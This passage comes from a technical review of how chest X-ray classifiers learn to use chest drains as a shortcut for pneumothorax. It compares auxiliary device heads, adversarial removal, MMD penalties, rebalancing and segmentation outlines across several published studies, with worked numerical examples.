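They tested these on a public set of 1,962 images labelled by radiologists and compared them with CheXNet, tCheXNet and a model from the team that released the test set. The table gives AUROC.

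| Model | All images | Pneumothorax with drain | Pneumothorax without drain | Change from all images to no drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet | 0.895 | 0.914 | 0.816 | −8.8% |
| tCheXNet | 0.844 | 0.858 | 0.787 | −6.8% |
| Model from the test set's team | 0.940 | – | 0.890 | −5.3% |
| Full-image model | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.0% |
| Patch model | 0.932 | 0.946 | 0.878 | −5.8% |
| U-Net | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.927 | +0.7% |
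| All three combined | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.948 | −1.0% |

The percentages understate the gap between treated and untreated patients because 80% of the pneumothorax images show drains, and these dominate the overall figure. CheXNet's AUROC is 10.7% lower for patients without a drain than for those with one.

The overall AUROCs match a weighted average of the AUROCs for pneumothorax with and without a drain, which implies that both use the same disease-free images as negatives. This makes the test more informative than an AUROC within each device group, because adding a fixed amount to the score of every image with a drain would raise the AUROC for pneumothorax with a drain but not the one without. The test still does not measure false positives in patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax.

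The bigger problem is that only 39 pneumothorax images had no drain. By the usual formula, an AUROC of 0.941 from so few cases has a standard error of about 0.026 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.89 to 0.99. A 5% fall, like the best earlier model's, could therefore be due to chance. The difference from CheXNet is more convincing because it is large and both models scored the same images.

If the equal performance is real, something other than a device head must explain it. Cropping to the lungs might help by removing the part of the tube outside the chest, but the patch model crops even more tightly and still did worse on images without drains. Drains often end near the top or bottom of the lung, so the patches may make them more prominent. The training data could also matter. The 25,173 images from private sources included 6,597 with pneumothorax and 5,742 with a drain, but Graf and colleagues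 do not report how many had both.

Their drain detector is still useful in searching for missed pneumothoraces, because it can exclude patients whose doctors already know of a problem. It reached an AUROC of 0.977 for standard chest tubes and 0.987 for pigtail catheters, which are thinner drains with a curled end. The team ran the whole system on 20,000 studies to look for pneumothoraces that the radiologist's report had missed, skipping patients with a detected drain. The system flagged 62 studies, and a radiologist confirmed a missed pneumothorax in nine.

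Filtering out treated patients in this way prevents false alarms caused by drains, as long as the detector finds the drain. It does not help when the pneumothorax model misses an untreated patient. Adding the filter takes little compute. The coding agent in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* trained its drain detector in 30 minutes on a single graphics card.

### A commercial model trained on 124 findings

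In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) provide the most favourable evidence for device labels. They argue that networks rely on drains partly because most datasets do not label drains as a separate finding. Their model, Annalise CXR, learned to detect 124 findings, including drains, and they predicted that it would detect pneumothorax about as well when no drain was present as it did overall.

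The test set had 2,557 studies from a private Australian radiology practice and MIMIC-CXR. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled each study, with access to the patient's earlier and later images and any CT reports. The labels should therefore be much better than those taken from reports alone.

For simple pneumothorax, the model had an AUROC of 0.981 on the whole test set and 0.986 on studies without a drain. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.002 to 0.011, far from the 0.05 fall that the team had chosen as clinically important. For tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.997 and 0.998.

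These are good results for untreated patients, and they rule out a failure like the original drop from 0.94 to 0.77. They are weaker evidence that the model ignores drains. When the team calculated the AUROC without drains, they also excluded disease-free studies with drains, so the figure would be the same even if the model added a fixed amount to the score for a drain.

The overall AUROC is not sensitive to such an amount either. In the published counts, 101 of the 166 simple pneumothoraces had a drain, while about 93% of the other studies had none, so misaligned pairs make up only 3% of the pairs in the overall figure. The results would fit an AUROC of about 0.98 in every comparison, but they would also fit 0.99 for aligned pairs, 0.95 among studies with drains, and only 0.79 for misaligned pairs. The test set contained at least 169 studies with a drain and no pneumothorax, enough for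 a useful check, but Seah and colleagues do not report a separate result for them.

The study also had no control model trained without device labels, so the good performance could have other causes. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have done well across subgroups because it was already very good at finding pneumothorax. The test images also came from the same sources as the training images.

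The team's only evidence for the role of the labels, which they call circumstantial, comes from patients who were not upright. This was the only subgroup tested that had no label of its own in training, and it had the largest fall in AUROC, to 0.968. A fall would be likely whatever labels were used, because the air in a pneumothorax spreads across the front of the chest when a patient lies down, which makes it harder to see.

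Annalise.ai, which sells the model, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were seconded to it. The other two, including Oakden-Rayner, who led the original work on drains, declared no competing interests.

A later study by the same company, *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023), evaluated a newer version of the model on the same test set. The model detected breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central venous catheters with AUROCs above 0.99. It was less accurate at judging whether a device was in a satisfactory position, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91. The study did not cover chest drains or pneumothorax.

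According to Tang and colleagues, a single network classifies all the findings, so information about tubes is available to its pneumothorax output. Detecting devices this accurately does not show whether or how the disease outputs use that information.

There is weak evidence that separate labels do not keep outputs independent. The model failed to flag ten poorly placed breathing tubes, and all ten patients also had a feeding tube or an endoscope in place. Tang and colleagues suspect that the second device interfered with the model's assessment of the breathing tube. But this could be a coincidence, since patients on a ventilator usually have a feeding tube as well.

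### One finding as a stand-in for another

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding one disease to a radiograph raises a model's scores for unrelated diseases, which should not happen if separate labels are enough to keep findings apart. They edited the images with *RoentMod*, a generator that takes a real radiograph and a short text prompt, such as "edema" (fluid in the lungs), and adds that finding while trying to leave the rest of the anatomy unchanged.

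The team took radiographs with no reported abnormality and made six edited versions of each, adding an enlarged heart, oedema, pleural effusion, pneumonia, a hernia or a lung mass. They ran four existing models on the originals and the edited versions. Two were multi-label classifiers, which have one output per finding, and two were foundation models, which are large networks trained for many uses. To make the scores comparable, the team converted each score to its percentile among that model's scores across the whole dataset.

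Scores rose in all four models for findings that the team had not added. Even in Ark+, the least affected foundation model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. In a multi-label classifier trained on four datasets, adding a mass, an effusion, oedema or an enlarged heart strongly changed every score. Each finding had its own label and output, as a disease and a device would in a network with an auxiliary head.

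The edits explain part of this. Radiologists who reviewed 800 edited images judged 93% realistic, but they also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of those edited to show oedema and in 35% to 50% of those edited to show other findings. A higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore be correct. The comparison also lacked images that RoentMod had processed without adding a disease, so some of the rise could come from traces of the editing. A higher hernia score after the team added oedema is harder to justify medically, though such traces could contribute to it.

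Cooke and colleagues then trained the network on 65,315 real ChestX-ray14 images and 136,000 edited synthetic ones, made by generating normal radiographs and adding one finding at a time. For findings not in the prompt, the training target was how often the radiologists had seen them in similar edited images. For example, if an enlarged heart appeared in 40% of images edited to show pneumonia, the target for an enlarged heart in those images would be 0.40. This keeps the network from learning that findings missing from the prompt are always absent from the image.

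The table compares the new model with an existing multi-label classifier trained on real ChestX-ray14 images. Each cell gives the existing model's AUROC, then the new model's.

| Finding | ChestX-ray14 | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Oedema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
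| Pleural effusion | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.91 | – |
| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

AUROC rose in 21 of 23 comparisons and fell slightly for lung masses on MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. The existing model came from a different research group and used a different data split, so the edited images may not account for the whole gain. In a repeat of the editing test, the new model's scores for findings the team had not added were much more stable. However, it now tended to score a finding too low when another was present, because each edited training image had only one added finding. A similar mistake with drains would lower the pneumothorax score in treated patients.

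The study did not test devices or pneumothorax. It is relevant to device heads mainly because separate labels did not prevent one finding from affecting the score for another. New images that broke the link between findings corrected this, an approach closer to balancing than to adding a head.

### Turning the auxiliary head up and down

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) use an auxiliary head to test whether a model's errors depend on how much its encoder represents an attribute. The attributes were age and race, not devices, but the results are directly relevant to what an auxiliary head does.

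The procedure has four steps:

1. Add an attribute head to the disease network and multiply the gradient it sends to the encoder by a chosen number. A positive number strengthens the attribute in the encoder, as an ordinary auxiliary head does. Zero leaves the network unchanged, and a negative number reverses the gradient and weakens the attribute.
2. Train many networks across a range of these numbers. Brown and colleagues used 25 values and five training runs for each, or 125 networks.
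3. Use a linear probe to measure how much information about the attribute each encoder holds.
4. Check whether networks that encode more of the attribute also have more unequal error rates between patient groups.

If errors become more unequal as the network encodes the attribute more strongly, the network is probably using the attribute as a shortcut. The team looked at error rates because disease AUROC alone can be misleading. Pleural effusion networks trained on data with a strong link between age and disease had a higher average AUROC (0.901) than those trained on the original data (0.882), but their errors depended much more on age.

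The team trained the networks on three versions of ChestX-ray14. Patients with an effusion were on average about three years older than those without in the original data, 11 years older in the biased version, and nearly the same age in the balanced version. Networks that encoded age more strongly tended to have more unequal errors in the original data (rank correlation of magnitude 0.22), and this relationship was much stronger in the biased data (0.67). It was not significant in the balanced data.

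The clearest comparison is between networks that encoded age equally well, with age predictable to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Among these, error rates changed by about 47% per decade of age after training on biased data and by 1.6% after training on balanced data. Networks trained on the original data without an age head predicted age with an average error of 11.8 years, so a positive age head had probably strengthened the age encoding in the networks trained on balanced data. The stronger encoding caused no apparent harm.

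If drains behave the same way, a device head would be fairly safe in a network trained on balanced data but risky in one trained on an ordinary archive. A team that wants the encoder to separate drains from lung signs should therefore also balance the data. Age is a much weaker clue to effusion than a drain is to pneumothorax, so any remaining imbalance could matter more for drains.

Unequal errors can also have causes other than shortcuts. The team's network for photographs of skin conditions encoded age strongly and was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. Changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on this difference, so the team concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Shortcuts could also turn out not to be the main reason that models miss small, untreated pneumothoraces.

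The same procedure would work for drains if the attribute head predicted drains and the outcome were a measure of device dependence, such as the gap between aligned and misaligned AUROC. However, the test needs a wide range of encoding strengths, and a standard pneumothorax network may already encode drains almost perfectly because devices are easy to detect. A positive head would then add little, and most of the range would have to come from reversing the gradient.

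## Adversarial removal of device information

Training with an auxiliary head makes the encoder represent the drain more clearly. Adversarial removal uses the same two heads but trains the encoder so that its output no longer shows whether the image contains a drain. The classification head then cannot use the drain as a sign of pneumothorax.

### Gradient reversal

In this method, researchers call the device head the adversary. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the usual way to train it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), where the aim was to make a network trained on one collection of images work on another. Each training step has four parts:

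1. The encoder turns a batch of images into lists of numbers.
2. From these numbers, the disease head predicts pneumothorax and the adversary predicts the drain.
3. The parameters of each head change to lower that head's own loss.
4. The encoder's parameters change to lower the disease loss and to raise the adversary's loss.

The fourth part needs only a small addition between the encoder and the adversary, called a gradient reversal layer. On the way forward, the layer passes the numbers on unchanged. On the way back, when training works out how each parameter should change, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ. The encoder therefore minimises

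L_disease − λL_device,

while the adversary minimises L_device. The layer has no parameters to learn, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the intended result as features that the adversary can distinguish as little as possible.

Suppose the encoder's output is a single number, 2 for images with a drain and −2 for images without, and the adversary converts these to drain probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The reversed gradient pushes the two numbers together, whereas an ordinary device head would push them further apart. If training could move the outputs directly, one step of size 1 with λ = 1 would take them to 1.88 and −1.88. Once both reach 0, the adversary gives every image a drain probability of 0.5, and its loss is 0.69, the same as guessing.

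If the adversary stayed fixed, the numbers would pass 0 and switch signs, so that images with a drain had negative numbers and the others had positive ones. The adversary's loss would then be very high, but the drain would be as easy to detect as before, with the sign reversed. The adversary therefore has to keep learning along with the encoder, and much of the practical difficulty is in getting it to keep up.

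With the best possible adversary, the device loss equals H(D) − I(D; Z). H(D) is the loss from knowing only how common drains are, which is 0.69 when half the images show one. I(D; Z) is the mutual information between the drain D and the encoder's output Z, which is zero when they are unrelated. Apart from a constant, the encoder then minimises

L_disease + λI(D; Z).

In the 2,000-image example, an encoder that represents only the drain lowers the disease loss by 0.13, from 0.69 to 0.56, but its output has a mutual information of 0.69 with the drain. If the penalty weight λ is above about 0.19 (0.13 divided by 0.69), this encoder has a higher total loss than one that represents nothing.

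### Penalties that need no adversary

Instead of training a second network to find the drain, researchers can measure directly how much the encoder's outputs differ between images with and without one. The most common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(z, z′) + average k(w, w′) − 2 × average k(z, w).

Here z and z′ are outputs for two images with a drain, and w and w′ are outputs for two images without one. The kernel k measures the similarity of two outputs. It is usually the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If images with a drain are no more similar to each other than to images without one, the terms cancel and MMD² is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, this happens only when the outputs for the two groups have identical distributions. Training adds λ × MMD² to the disease loss.

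The penalty's effectiveness depends on the kernel width σ. Suppose the output is 1 for every image with a drain and 0 for every other image. With σ = 1, MMD² is 0.79. With σ = 10, it is only 0.01, so the penalty barely reflects the difference. With σ = 0.1, it is close to its maximum of 2, but small changes in the outputs barely affect it, so the gradient is almost zero. Researchers therefore often sum kernels of several widths.

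MMD has no adversary that can fall behind, but it has to estimate two distributions from one batch of images. In the 2,000-image example, a batch of 32 contains an average of only four images from each misaligned group. If 95% of the images were aligned, the average would be less than one per group.

### Why the penalty must apply within each disease class

Both methods, as described so far, require the output to be unrelated to the presence of a drain across all images. This requirement is wrong when drains and disease are correlated, because a model that recognises the disease correctly will not meet it.

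Suppose the disease is perfectly visible in the 2,000-image example. A perfect classifier flags 750 of the 1,000 images with a drain and 250 of the 1,000 without, so its output is correlated with the drain. For a yes-or-no output to be independent of the drain, the classifier has to flag the same number of images in each group. If it flags 500 in each, it misses 250 pneumothoraces in patients with drains and raises 250 false alarms in patients without. It is right on 1,500 of the 2,000 images, or 75%.

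Any number between 250 and 750 gives 500 errors in total, and any number outside that range gives more. In general, if half the images show disease, half show a drain, and a share *a* (at least half) is aligned, the highest possible accuracy is 1.5 − *a*, or 55% at 95% alignment.

The 500 errors also follow a pattern, because the classifier that flags 500 on each side has learned to treat the drain as evidence against pneumothorax. It detects every untreated pneumothorax but only two thirds of the treated ones. Among disease-free patients, it flags a third of those without a drain and none of those with one. Its misaligned AUROC would be 1 and its aligned AUROC 0.67, so the penalty would have replaced one kind of device dependence with another.

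The remedy is to require independence from drain status separately among patients with the disease and among patients without it. A perfect classifier meets this requirement because it flags every patient with the disease and no others, whether or not they have a drain. Researchers can train one adversary for each disease class or give a single adversary the disease label as an extra input. With maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), they compute the discrepancy within each class and add the two results.

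The practical effect of the mistake depends on λ, because training only approaches independence. In the 2,000-image example, an encoder that represents the disease perfectly and nothing else has mutual information of 0.13 with the drain and lowers the disease loss by 0.69. With the penalty applied across all images, this encoder is worse than one that represents nothing only if λ exceeds 5.3. At 95% alignment, that threshold falls to 1.4.

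Rebalancing the data first so that disease and drain are unrelated removes the conflict, because a perfect classifier's output is then unrelated to the drain too. However, a penalty across all images can still miss dependence that cancels out. On balanced data, a model could flag all pneumothoraces and no disease-free images among patients with drains, while flagging 60% of pneumothoraces and 40% of disease-free images among patients without drains. It would flag half the images in each group.

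The choice also affects how to interpret the adversary's results. In the 2,000-image example, 75% of diseased images show a drain, so an adversary given only the disease label is right 75% of the time, with a loss of 0.56. Removal may therefore be complete even if the adversary is right much more than half the time. Measuring its AUROC within each disease class avoids this problem because chance is then 0.5.

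### Early tests on projection view and dataset source

The first chest radiograph studies of adversarial removal targeted information other than devices. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, used it to remove information about projection view, the direction in which the X-rays cross the chest. Portable machines take front-to-back films, so the sickest patients usually have those. In the CheXpert training images, however, the pneumonia label was positive for a smaller share of front-to-back films (2.1%) than back-to-front ones (3.9%).

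Their adversary takes only the final pneumonia score as input, not the encoder's full output. The team trained the adversary on the whole training set before each single-batch update of the classifier, so that the adversary never fell far behind the classifier. After training, a network could no longer predict the view from the pneumonia score better than chance. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia on held-out CheXpert images and on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital.

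| Method | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View supplied to the classification head as an input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Matching the share of pneumonia by discarding images | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Weighting | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Adversarial removal lowered performance by 0.044 at the training hospital and raised it by 0.036 at the other hospital. This pattern would be expected if the model had stopped using a cue that is reliable only in its training archive. However, the team repeated the training only three times, and the CheXpert test set had only 100 images with pneumonia.

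The poor results for weighting are less convincing. The prevalence figures imply weights of about 1.1 for pneumonia on front-to-back films and 0.6 on the others. Weights this mild should change a network very little, so the 0.106 fall in home AUROC suggests a problem with the training rather than with weighting itself.

The adversary in this study also applied the penalty across all images. This required little loss of accuracy because pneumonia was rare in both views. Errors on fewer than one image in 100 would be enough to make a perfect classifier flag the same share of images in each view.

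Robinson, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, applied the method to dataset source. Early COVID-19 training sets combined several collections, so a network could recognise the collection instead of the disease. In the published version, which has the same title, Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022) used a set whose 421 COVID-19 images all came from four small collections. A fifth collection supplied every normal image and all but 28 of the 6,040 images of other pneumonias.

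They kept a pretrained encoder frozen and trained a small network on its output, with gradient reversal between that network and a classifier for the source. At the end of each pass through the data, they trained the source classifier until it stopped improving, which made the results vary less from run to run. They then fitted a new classifier to measure how much source information remained. The new classifier's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.56 with an encoder pretrained on chest radiographs.

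Adversarial removal raised the AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.55 to 0.68 on an outside Chinese dataset, but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.90 on the training collections. Two other encoders gave similar results. Blacking out everything except the lungs and equalising the contrast helped less, with an outside AUROC of 0.65. Even after adversarial removal, average accuracy over the three diagnoses was 49% on the outside data, compared with 33% for guessing.

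The model retained more source information than 0.56 suggests. An AUROC of 0.90 averaged over three diagnoses means the AUROC for COVID-19 alone was at least 0.70. Since nearly every image from the four small collections showed COVID-19, the disease score still separated those collections from the large one. Because disease and source were so closely linked, no penalty could have removed the source information and kept the diagnosis.

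### A benchmark of removal methods

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, provide the broadest recent comparison. They tested adversarial removal, three penalties and rebalancing on three tasks, each with its own shortcut:

- telling low handwritten digits from high ones, with pen thickness as the shortcut
- recognising pleural effusion in CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the shortcut
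- recognising drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut

None of the shortcuts was a device.

The team selected the training images so that 95% were aligned. The rebalancing method repeated images from the rarer combinations. In the adversarial method, a single encoder output fed both heads. Three other methods split the output into two halves, one for the disease and one for the shortcut, and used a penalty to discourage any relationship between them. The penalties were distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Distance correlation measures relationships of any shape and is zero only when the halves are independent. The mutual information method trains an extra network to estimate how much information the halves share.

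The table shows AUROC on test images where the link was reversed, so that only 5% were aligned. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the features used for effusion (chance is 50%).

| Method | Digits | Pleural effusion | Eye scans | Sex identified from effusion features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
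| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Adversarial with rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Mutual information with rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |
| MMD with rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% |

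On the chest radiographs, rebalancing accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Adding distance correlation raised AUROC by 0.01, far less than the spread of 0.04 to 0.05 between training runs. It helped more on the eye scans, where the results of rebalancing alone varied a lot. The mutual information method did well without rebalancing, but it took 52 minutes to train on CheXpert, compared with two minutes for rebalancing. On the digits, it took more than eight hours.

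On CheXpert, adversarial removal did better than standard training but much worse than rebalancing. One likely reason is that it applied the penalty across all images. At 95% alignment, a yes-or-no output that is independent of sex can be at most 55% accurate on the training data, so the two parts of the loss conflicted. This cannot be the whole explanation, because rebalancing removes the conflict, and adding the adversary to rebalancing still made the result worse (0.72 compared with 0.84).

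Müller and Berens suggest that MMD performed poorly because it is sensitive to the distribution of the features. A simpler possible cause is that they used it to compare the two halves of the output with each other, not images with and without the shortcut. Two halves that contain exactly the same numbers have an MMD of zero, although each carries all the information in the other. Consistent with this, after training on the digits with MMD and rebalancing, a classifier could identify the pen thickness from the digit half 98% of the time, compared with 80% after standard training. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence about MMD as a way to compare images with and without a drain.

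The last column of the table also shows that the information encoded in a model's features can be a poor guide to what the model uses. Rebalancing and adversarial removal left about the same amount of information about sex in the features (67% and 69%), but the AUROC on reversed data was 0.84 with rebalancing and 0.64 with adversarial removal.

Some features of the benchmark limit how far its results apply to drains. The encoder produced only four numbers for each image, far fewer than a DenseNet-121, which left much less room for unwanted information. The team also chose the final version of each network by its validation loss, which favours the shortcut when the validation images contain it. The benchmark's 95% link is also stronger than the one between drains and pneumothorax in most archives. When the team weakened the link to 85% or less, no method improved much on standard training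 for the digits, though several still helped on CheXpert.

For real drains, Kina and Petersen report that a class-conditional adversary lowered the aligned AUROC from 0.995 under standard training to about 0.69 and raised the misaligned AUROC from 0.23 to about 0.68.

### Diagnostic information lost with the device

Kina and Petersen object that such methods discard everything in the encoder's output that correlates with the shortcut, which can include signs of the disease. Applying the penalty within each disease class partly answers this objection, because the encoder can then keep any sign that is equally common in patients with and without a drain.

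A within-class penalty does not help with signs that differ between treated and untreated patients. The lung sign in the earlier example appears in 90% of untreated pneumothoraces, 60% of treated ones and 10% of disease-free patients. A model that flags every patient with the sign ignores the drain. But it flags more of the untreated cases than the treated ones, so the penalty treats its output as dependent on the drain.

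If the lung sign is the only evidence and the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, a model that satisfies the penalty exactly can find at most 60% of pneumothoraces in either group. It would miss a third of the untreated cases it could have detected from the sign, and untreated patients need the model most. A strong penalty on drains is therefore risky unless the labels count only visible pneumothoraces, and a team should check sensitivity in untreated patients at several values of λ.

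A lower AUROC on the home archive does not necessarily mean that the model has lost diagnostic information. The studies of view and source both also found a gain on external data, which is hard to explain if the penalty had mainly removed signs of disease. Janizek and colleagues add that the loss may partly reflect the labels. Pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, so the radiologist's report may draw on how ill the patient was, which the view partly indicates.

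Kina and Petersen also state that these methods do not work with frozen encoders. This is true of methods that change the encoder itself, but Trivedi and colleagues avoided the restriction by placing a small trainable network between the frozen encoder and the two heads.

### When the adversary is too weak

An encoder's output may still contain information about a drain when the adversary cannot detect it. Suppose one output value is 0 for every image without a drain and either 2 or −2, equally often, for images with one. Logistic regression on this value does best by giving every image a drain probability of 0.5, so a linear adversary has the same loss as guessing. A classification head with a hidden layer could still recognise the drain perfectly, because it can separate values near 0 from values far from it. An MMD penalty that compared only average outputs would also miss the difference,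 but one with a Gaussian kernel would detect it.

The adversary should therefore be at least as flexible as the classification head. After training, researchers can test the encoder for remaining device information with several kinds of new classifiers. This catches cases where the adversary was flexible enough but did not keep up with the encoder during training. In the benchmark by Müller and Berens, such a test identified sex 69% of the time and the eye-scan filter 76% of the time after adversarial training, so removal was far from complete. Trivedi and colleagues tested only with logistic regression, which could have missed information encoded like the 2 and −2 above.

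The problem is much easier when the adversary receives only the final score, as in the study of projection view, because even a small network can learn almost any relationship between one number and a yes-or-no label.

### Leaving the device in the features

An adversary on the score also serves a different purpose from one on the encoder's output. The first benchmark studies aim for features that contain no trace of the shortcut, but a patient is affected only by how the model uses those features. In the study by Janizek and colleagues, the features still clearly separated the two views after adversarial training on the score. However, the direction that separated the views had become almost unrelated to the one that separated healthy from abnormal images, with the correlation between them falling from 0.197 to 0.008.

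Keeping drain information in the features lets the same network report drains as well as pneumothorax, which helps a hospital filter out patients who have already had treatment. It also preserves lung signs that happen to correlate with drains.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, propose a penalty on use alone. If z is the encoder's output and s(z) is the disease score before its conversion to a probability, they first find a direction v in which z changes when a drain is present. The penalty measures how strongly s depends on movement in that direction:

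L = L_disease + λ × average of ν(z, v)².

In the simplest version, ν is the slope of the score along v, which is w·v for a linear head with weights w. Suppose z has one number for a lung sign and one for the drain. In the 2,000-image example, the lung sign doubles the odds of pneumothorax and the drain multiplies them by 9, so their weights are log 2 = 0.69 and log 9 = 2.2. The penalty depends only on the drain's weight. Reducing that weight to zero doesn't constrain the lung sign's weight, and it leaves the drain information in z.

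Other versions multiply the slope by the amount of the drain feature in the image, or compare the score before and after replacing that feature with another patient's.

#### A test with no misaligned training images

Fel and colleagues tried removing device information from a model trained on CheXpert images. All 576 training images with pneumothorax showed a drain, and none of the 576 without pneumothorax did. Balancing is impossible with this training set because it has no images of pneumothorax without a drain, or of a drain without pneumothorax. A within-class adversary also fails, because all images in a class have the same drain status. A penalty across all images would remove information about the disease along with information about the drain.

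The missing information has to come from outside the training set. The team used a frozen encoder, RAD-DINO, with a linear head, and found the drain direction, v, from 600 further radiographs, 150 from each of the four groups. With drain labels, v is the average encoder output for images with a drain minus the average for images without one, scaled to length 1. Because pneumothorax was equally common in images with and without a drain, the difference should mostly reflect the drain and not the disease.

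To find the direction without using drain labels, the team followed these steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the encoder's output as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. This one had 12,288 features, with 64 active at a time.
2. Keep the 120 features that best separate training images with and without pneumothorax.
3. Ask a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to score each feature from 0 to 10 according to whether it marks a tube or line. In a separate run, ask instead whether it marks any cue that is not evidence of pneumothorax.
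4. Score the 600 radiographs by how active the highest-rated features are. Within each disease class, treat the top 40% as having the cue and the bottom 40% as lacking it.
5. Pair images from the two ends and compute the average difference, adding further directions in which the pairs differ.

The broader question also identified ECG leads, text printed on the film and the image border, which a corrected model might otherwise start relying on. Both versions recovered the drain well, producing directions that contained almost all of the direction computed from drain labels.

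The procedure still depends on drain labels in two steps. The team selected the 600 radiographs to be balanced by drain status. They also chose the settings, including the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients with drain labels. A hospital without such labels could not repeat either step.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with standard training and 56.0% when the same head trained on balanced data. The penalties closed most of this gap when they used a direction from drain labels, and some versions that used directions chosen by the language model matched or exceeded the balanced result. Each group had 25 test patients, so small differences mean little. The comparison also favoured the language model, because its results came from up to eight directions and the drain-label results came from one. The team found that eight directions worked better than one for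 both kinds of label.

Matching the balanced result is a modest achievement, because an accuracy of 56% is close to the 50% expected by chance. Even the better models were therefore of little use for the patients they classified least accurately. Even allowing for the small groups, this suggests that a linear head on this encoder had learned little about the lungs from so few images, and stopping a model from using the drain does not teach it to recognize signs of disease.

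A new head could also have been trained directly on the 600 balanced radiographs, as in deep feature reweighting. Comparing the two methods would show whether the labels are more useful for finding a direction than for fitting the head.

The experiment also cannot distinguish removing drain information from the features from not using it. With a frozen encoder and a linear head, setting the weight along v to zero gives the same scores as deleting that direction from the features. Methods that deleted it did about as well as the penalties. A difference could appear only with a more flexible head or an encoder that is still being trained, and Fel and colleagues did not test either on chest radiographs.

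## Training with outlines of the disease

Most of the methods described so far require someone to name the device first, and many need it labelled on every training image. Another approach is to show the network where the disease is. For pneumothorax, a radiologist draws an outline or box around the trapped air, and the network has to find that region as well as give the right label. A drain suggests a pneumothorax but doesn't show where the lung's edge runs.

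### How an outline changes the training signal

A network trained on ordinary labels learns only that something in the image is associated with pneumothorax. An outline labels every pixel, 1 inside the pneumothorax and 0 elsewhere. A segmentation network scores each pixel separately and minimises L_pixel, the usual loss averaged over pixels instead of whole images.

Images of treated patients teach a standard network to treat a chest drain as a sign of pneumothorax. When the trapped air is outlined, the same images also contain counterexamples, because any part of a drain outside the outline is labelled 0 (no disease). Disease-free images need no outlines, because all their pixels are labelled 0.

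Suppose each pneumothorax in the 2,000-image example covers 5% of its image. A network that uses no information from the image gets its lowest loss, 0.117, by scoring every pixel 0.025. If it can detect only whether the image shows a drain, it can score pixels 0.0375 in images with a drain and 0.0125 in the rest, which lowers the loss by about 3%. With image labels, detecting the drain lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.56, or 19%.

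However, a drain also shows which side the pneumothorax is on. If the air is always in the same half of the image as the drain, a network can reduce the loss by 14% by scoring that half 0.075 and the other half 0. An outline therefore weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. A box weakens it less, because it also includes ribs, normal lung and often part of the tube.

### Two network designs

In one design, a segmentation network first produces a map of pixel scores, and a classifier turns the map into a disease score. The simplest classifiers use the highest pixel score or the area where scores exceed a cut-off. A drain can affect the disease score only by changing the map, unless the classifier also receives the image and can use the drain directly.

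In the other design, one encoder feeds a disease head and an outline head, and training minimises

L = L_label + λL_pixel.

This joint loss is convenient when only some images have outlines, since the rest can contribute through L_label alone. But on those images, the network can still lower its loss by using the drain. Learning to draw the outline also does not directly constrain which features the disease head uses, a weakness this design shares with auxiliary device heads.

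### Masking everything outside the lungs

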